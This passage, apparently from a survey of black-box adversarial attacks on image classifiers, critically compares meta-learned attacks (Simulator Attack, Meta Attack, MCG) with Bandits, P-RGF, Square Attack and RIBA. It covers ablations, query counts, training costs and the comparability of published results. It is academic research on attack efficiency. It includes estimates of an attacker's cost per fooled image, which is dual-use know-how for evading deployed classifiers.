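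Nothing in the methods rules out training on robust networks. Meta Attack needs only image gradients, which are as easy to compute for robust networks as for ordinary ones. The Simulator trains on recorded queries and scores, which can be collected from attacks on robust networks even when the attacks fail. MCG could use a robust surrogate, and its training loss might even become more informative, because the loss is zero whenever a perturbation already fools the surrogate, and a robust surrogate would be fooled less often.

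Training the Simulator on a mix of standard and robust networks would be more interesting than training it on robust networks alone. An attacker usually doesn't know how the target was trained, and a surrogate that suits one kind of target does badly on the other. Meta-learning is meant to solve this kind of problem, where the surrogate has to adjust to the target after a few queries. A mixed training set would be a harder test of Simulator Attack than a new architecture, since the Simulator would have to learn two different ways that scores respond to a perturbation.

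Fine-tuning could undo some of the benefit of a robust surrogate, however. Djilani and colleagues found that LGV, an attack that first trains its surrogate further at a high learning rate, gained little from starting with a robust network. They tested ten of the networks produced by this extra training, and AutoAttack fooled all ten on every image. MCG also fine-tunes its surrogate, but only the last three layers and at a learning rate of 0.0003 instead of LGV's 0.1. It is not known whether a robust surrogate would stay robust under this milder fine-tuning.

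## How much of the gain comes from meta-training

A meta-learned attack can save queries through what its network learned before the attack and what it learns from the target during the attack. An ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a method, can show how much each contributes. Training gives some benefit in the published ablations of Simulator Attack, Meta Attack and the Meta Conditional Generator (MCG), but not all of them show that the benefit comes from meta-learning.

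### A simulator with no training

Ma and colleagues ran Simulator Attack with three versions of its ResNet-34: one with random weights, one trained on the recorded queries without meta-learning, and the meta-trained Simulator. All three kept learning from the target's scores during the attack. The target was PyramidNet-272 on CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 4.6, and every untargeted attack succeeded. The first row below shows Bandits, which uses no simulator.

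| Simulator | Mean queries | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bandits) | 151 | 110 | n/a |
| Random weights | 105 | 52 | 1,470 |
| Ordinary training | 102 | 52 | 1,374 |
| Meta-training | 92 | 52 | 834 |

Simulator Attack uses 59 fewer queries on average than Bandits. A simulator with random weights accounts for 46 of these, ordinary training for another 3, and meta-training for the remaining 10. The median query count is the same for all three simulators, so meta-training seems to help only on hard images. Over 1,000 images, a difference of 10 in the mean is 10,000 queries in total, and as few as eight images could account for it. Ma and colleagues report no repeated runs.

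It is surprising that a randomly initialized network helps so much, because after the warm-up it has taken only ten gradient steps on 20 nearly identical images. That is hardly enough to learn how the target responds to small changes.

A more likely explanation is that the image keeps moving whatever the simulator returns. Each iteration moves it 0.1 along the running gradient estimate, so reaching the edge of the perturbation budget takes at least 46 steps. Bandits uses two queries per step, so 92 in all. Simulator Attack queries the target for the first ten steps and then for every fifth, so the same 46 steps take 34 queries. Bandits might save many of the same queries by taking longer steps, or several steps per pair of queries. Ma and colleagues don't report testing this.

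The comparison between ordinary training and meta-training isolates the effect of meta-training fairly well, because both networks learned from the same recordings. But it covers only one target in an easy setting. Meta-training could matter more for targeted attacks or under an L-infinity budget, where the attack needs a more accurate simulator. The test also omits an obvious alternative, starting from an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

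### One training classifier or several

Du and colleagues compared Meta Attack's meta-trained network with one that started from random weights. On average across three datasets, meta-training raised the success rate by 7% and reduced the L2 distortion by 16% and the number of queries by 30%. They suggest that with enough fine-tuning, a network that starts from random weights eventually works like a meta-trained one.

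The MNIST experiments included two more starting points. One was a network trained in the ordinary way to predict the gradients of a single classifier. The other was meta-trained on four classifiers, using gradients estimated from queries instead of exact ones. Each cell gives the success rate, the mean L2 distortion and the mean number of queries.

| Starting network | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
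| Random weights | 91.2%, 1.96, 1,721 | 89.5%, 2.81, 3,040 |
| Ordinary training, one classifier | 100%, 1.93, 1,899 | 100%, 2.80, 2,905 |
| Meta-training, exact gradients | 100%, 1.78, 1,103 | 100%, 2.66, 1,971 |
| Meta-training, estimated gradients | 100%, 1.77, 1,130 | 100%, 2.42, 2,105 |

Du and colleagues conclude that a network trained on one classifier works about as well as one with random weights. In untargeted attacks, the trained network even takes more queries on average, but it succeeds on the 88 images in 1,000 that the random network fails on. If the two networks did equally well on the other 912, those 88 would have to average about 3,740 queries each to explain the higher mean, which is plausible for hard images. Ordinary training on one classifier therefore seems to help.

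Meta-training still uses 42% fewer queries than ordinary training in untargeted attacks and 32% fewer in targeted ones. However, the meta-trained network also learned from several classifiers instead of one. Even without Reptile, a network trained on gradients from several classifiers should learn what classifiers have in common. The comparison doesn't include ordinary training on all of those gradients pooled together. Meta Attack's published pseudocode takes one inner step per task, which makes Reptile the same as pooled training. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the whole advantage comes from something other than meta-learning, most likely the additional classifiers.

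Du and colleagues also don't test the attack without any network. An attacker without one could reuse the last measured slopes between rounds of finite differences, since successive gradients are usually similar.

The paper's main results give lower counts for the meta-trained network than the table does, 749 and 1,299, and the paper does not explain the difference. The counts differ by a factor of about 1.5, which is nearly as large as the benefit of meta-training over random weights in the table.

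### How much the generator gains from adapting

Yin and colleagues tested MCG's stages on ImageNet. The table also includes a result from their comparison with transfer attacks, in which the meta-trained generator did not adapt to each image. Each cell gives the success rate of the first guess and the mean number of queries when Square Attack continues from that guess.

| Version | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
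|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | n/a, 72.8 | n/a, 82.6 |
| Pre-trained generator | 35.2%, 48.6 | 46.1%, 39.1 |
| Meta-trained, no adaptation | 56.8%, n/a | 70.0%, n/a |
| Adapted to each image with a fixed surrogate | 57.9%, 35.3 | 70.4%, 30.0 |
| Surrogate also updated with the target's scores | 60.1%, 31.7 | 71.3%, 24.8 |

The largest rise in first-guess success comes with meta-training, at 22 to 24 percentage points. But this stage also changes the training goal, from imitating the output of projected gradient descent to fooling the surrogate directly. TREMBA also trains its generator to fool surrogates directly, but without inner and outer updates. Yin and colleagues don't test MCG's generator with the new goal and ordinary training, so the goal alone might explain most of the rise.

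MCG's generator makes almost as good a first guess without adapting during the attack, although meta-learning is meant to prepare a network for quick adaptation. Adapting to the image raises its success rate by 1.1 percentage points on ResNet-18 and 0.4 on VGG-16, and also adapting to the target model's scores adds another 2.2 and 0.9. Ten ImageNet classes have only 500 validation images, so each success rate has a standard error of about two points.

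Pre-training saves more queries than meta-training does. The full method saves 41 queries on ResNet-18 and 58 on VGG-16. The pre-trained generator alone saves 24 and 44 of these, and using the target's scores saves the last four or five.

Yin and colleagues also replaced Reptile with MAML in CIFAR-10 attacks. With Square Attack, the MAML version averaged 42, 46, 107 and 27 queries on the four targets, compared with 40, 48, 58 and 30 for Reptile. The difference was clear only on the third target, VGG-19. This test also lacks a version without meta-learning.

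### One ordinary surrogate

P-RGF, which biases its random directions towards a surrogate's gradient, needs only one network with ordinary training. In Ma and colleagues' L2 test on PyramidNet-272, P-RGF averaged 64 queries with a ResNet-110 surrogate, while Simulator Attack averaged 92 after training on recordings from fourteen networks.

Simulator Attack has a lower mean query count than P-RGF in 17 of the 19 untargeted comparisons on undefended models. The two exceptions are the L2 and L-infinity tests on PyramidNet-272 with CIFAR-10. In the L2 test, Simulator Attack still has the lower median, at 52 queries to 62, so P-RGF's lower mean comes from the harder images. In the L-infinity test, P-RGF leads slightly, with a mean of 742 queries to 779. On CIFAR-100, Simulator Attack needs roughly half as many queries as P-RGF. On Tiny ImageNet, it needs 8% to 13% fewer, and its success rate is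 5 to 13 percentage points higher.

Part of Simulator Attack's lead comes from the attack it builds on. It extends Bandits, while P-RGF extends RGF, which takes more queries. The table shows how much each extension reduces the number of queries relative to its base attack, in untargeted L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 with 100% success.

| Target | RGF → P-RGF | Saving | Bandits → Simulator Attack | Saving |
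|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet-272 | 216 → 64 | 70% | 151 → 92 | 39% |
| GDAS | 168 → 40 | 76% | 66 → 34 | 48% |
| WRN-28 | 153 → 76 | 50% | 107 → 48 | 55% |
| WRN-40 | 150 → 73 | 51% | 98 → 51 | 48% |

By this measure, one ordinary surrogate does at least as well as the meta-trained Simulator on three of the four targets. A weaker starting point leaves more room for improvement, so the percentages favour P-RGF somewhat. A fairer test would compare Simulator Attack with a version of Bandits that uses the surrogate's gradient, but Ma and colleagues don't include this comparison.

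### Why Meta Attack beats Bandits in one paper and loses in another

Du and colleagues report an average of 1,583 queries for Meta Attack and 4,491 for Bandits on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Ma and colleagues report 1,853 for Meta Attack and 107 for Bandits on WRN-28. The two Meta Attack averages are fairly close, but the Bandits averages differ by a factor of 42.

The size of the perturbation probably explains most of this. In Du and colleagues' test, the mean L2 distortion was about 0.34. They don't state their pixel scale, but their values probably span a range of about 1, because on a 0–255 scale 0.34 would be less than one step in a single pixel value. Ma and colleagues used values from 0 to 1 and allowed a distortion of up to 4.6, about 14 times as much.

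When an attack is allowed to change the image a lot, it can succeed with a poorly aimed change. If the loss is roughly linear, success depends on how far the image moves along the gradient. A change of length 4.6 whose cosine with the gradient is 0.074 moves it as far as a perfectly aimed change of length 0.34. By the formula for NES, 17 random directions, or 34 queries, are enough to reach that cosine. Bandits is good at finding rough directions with few queries. At Ma and colleagues' settings, Meta Attack uses 250 queries per round and measures slopes more accurately than the attack requires.

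Ma and colleagues' L-infinity test on WRN-28 fits this explanation. Its budget of 8/255 limits the L2 distortion to about 1.7, and the gap between the two attacks is much smaller. Each attack's cells give its success rate and mean number of queries.

| Test | L2 distortion | Meta Attack | Bandits | Ratio of mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, L2 | up to 4.6 | 98.6%, 1,853 | 100%, 107 | 17 |
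| Ma and colleagues, L-infinity | up to 1.7 | 92.7%, 2,198 | 99.4%, 611 | 3.6 |
| Du and colleagues | mean of about 0.34 | 94%, 1,583 | 91%, 4,491 | 0.35 |

Meta Attack may therefore be the better choice when the change has to be very small. The evidence is indirect because the experiments also differ in other ways. Ma and colleagues measured 125 coordinates per round instead of 500 and trained Meta Attack on fourteen networks instead of three. Each group also ran the rival attack itself, and Du and colleagues give no settings for Bandits. Running both attacks on one target with several budgets would settle the question.

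In a third set of results, from Yin and colleagues, Meta Attack averaged 602 to 759 queries on CIFAR-10 targets and succeeded on at least 99.8% of images, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255). In Ma and colleagues' tests at that budget, it averaged 1,987 to 3,456 queries and succeeded on 91% to 99%. NES also did much worse there, succeeding on 71% to 87% of images instead of at least 99%. Ma and colleagues' targets may be harder to attack, but their code may also be responsible, since they translated NES from another software library and added L-infinity support to Meta Attack themselves.

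### The cost of training

Ma and colleagues evaluated their own networks six million times to record the training data for one Simulator, then trained it for 72 hours on one graphics processor. On WRN-28, the attack using the trained Simulator needs 59 fewer queries per image than Bandits. If each local evaluation counted the same as a query to the target, the attacker would have to alter about 102,000 images to make up for the six million evaluations.

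Local evaluations are usually much cheaper, and they leave no trace on the target's server. At the 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries, 59 queries cost about 14 cents. If an hour on the graphics processor costs $1, the savings cover the 72 hours after about 500 images. This estimate excludes the cost of training the fourteen networks, of recording the attacks, and of fine-tuning during the attack, which takes about 66 gradient steps for an image that needs 48 queries.

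Meta-training looks much less worthwhile when the alternative is a simulator that starts from random weights. On PyramidNet-272, it saves 13 queries per image, or about three cents, so it takes about 2,300 images to recover the same $72. An attacker with fewer images would do better to skip meta-training and fine-tune a network with random weights.

Meta Attack's training takes much less computation. For CIFAR-10, it needs one gradient for each of 10,000 images on each of three classifiers, or 30,000 gradients. If the average saving of 30% applies to CIFAR-10, training saves roughly 680 queries per image. That is far more than the Simulator's training saves, but only because Meta Attack uses so many queries.

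Meta-training takes many more queries if the attacker has to estimate the training gradients from them, as in Du and colleagues' MNIST test. A full finite-difference gradient for a 28×28 image takes 1,568 queries. For 10,000 images and four classifiers, that comes to about 63 million.

### Attacks that need no training beforehand

Neither Square Attack nor RIBA, from Krone and colleagues, requires training before the attack. RIBA adapts a reinforcement-learning method called soft actor-critic and starts from scratch on every image. Its actor is a normal distribution over perturbations, with a separate mean and spread for each pixel value. Its critic is a network with one hidden layer of six units that predicts how well a perturbation will work on the target.

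The reward $r$ for a perturbation $v$ is the log-probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the true class. RIBA starts with five random perturbations and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a perturbation from the actor and query the target with it. Stop if the target misclassifies the image, and otherwise store the perturbation with its reward.
2. Update the critic $q$ 40 times on stored examples, to reduce the squared error $(q(v)-r)^2$.
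3. Update the actor 120 times to favour perturbations that the critic rates highly. A second term in its loss keeps the distribution broad, so that the search doesn't settle too early.

The critic is in effect a tiny simulator for one image that predicts a single number instead of a full set of logits. It learns only from the current attack, so RIBA relies entirely on adaptation.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, RIBA averaged 107 queries and Square Attack averaged 147. Both fooled the classifier on all 9,498 images. SimBA, another random search, averaged 233. However, Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 but ran the other attacks with their suggested settings. Their ImageNet tests are fairer in this respect because they reuse almost all of the settings tuned on CIFAR-10, and the results there are less clear. RIBA's median query count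 was 22.5% lower than the best rival's on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but Krone and colleagues concede that RIBA does slightly worse on average queries.

RIBA's average of 107 queries is well below Simulator Attack's averages of 248 to 779 on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, but this doesn't show that RIBA is better, because the two attacks were tested on different target networks. Square Attack averaged 147 queries on Krone and colleagues' ResNet-18, but between 166 and 342 on the four CIFAR-10 networks that Yin and colleagues attacked with nearly the same budget. Changing the target can therefore affect the average more than switching from Square Attack to RIBA.

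### Comparing results from different papers

In their survey *Back in Black*, Mahmood and colleagues explain why success rates from different papers are often not comparable. They collect published figures instead of rerunning the attacks, and describe how each paper defines success with three settings, $[w_c, w_q, w_\epsilon]$. Each is 1 if the definition includes a condition and 0 if it does not. For an altered image $x'$ found after $n$ queries, with query limit $Q$, the conditions are

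$$\big(x' \text{ is misclassified or } w_c=0\big), \qquad w_q\,(Q-n)\ge 0, \qquad w_\epsilon\,\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

Setting $w_q$ or $w_\epsilon$ to zero removes the corresponding condition. Mahmood and colleagues give Meta Attack the settings [1, 0, 0], so its success rate counts any misclassified image, whatever the number of queries or the size of the change. Square Attack, P-RGF and TREMBA get [1, 0, 1], which adds a limit on the size of the change. In one of the survey's examples, Square Attack succeeds on 92.2% of images and ZO-ADMM on at least 98%. ZO-ADMM's success rate is calculated without that limit, so it isn't necessarily the stronger attack.

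The settings are only a rough guide. For example, TREMBA is marked as having no query limit, although Huang and Zhang stopped their targeted attacks at 50,000 queries. Papers with the same settings can also use different classifiers, norms or budgets.

Where all of these match, a search with no prior training does better in the survey's figures. On ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, Square Attack averaged 73 queries on a ResNet-50 and 197 on Inception-v3. P-RGF averaged 388 and 812, even with a ResNet-152 as its surrogate, and had slightly lower success rates. The two papers may still have used different images or different copies of the networks.

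Comparing two attacks through a third that both papers tested can give contradictory answers. Ma and colleagues cite Square Attack but do not test it against Simulator Attack, so a reader might compare each with Bandits instead. In the Square Attack paper's ImageNet tests, Square Attack needed one-thirteenth to one-fifth as many queries as Bandits. In Ma and colleagues' L-infinity tests on CIFAR-10, Simulator Attack needed 63% to 77% as many as Bandits. By this comparison, Square Attack looks far better.

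The order reverses when both attacks are compared with Meta Attack. Simulator Attack needed 12% to 23% as many queries as Meta Attack in Ma and colleagues' tests, and Square Attack needed 28% to 50% as many in Yin and colleagues' tests, which used the same dataset and almost the same budget. By this comparison, Simulator Attack looks about twice as efficient as Square Attack. Only a test of both attacks on the same targets could show which is better.
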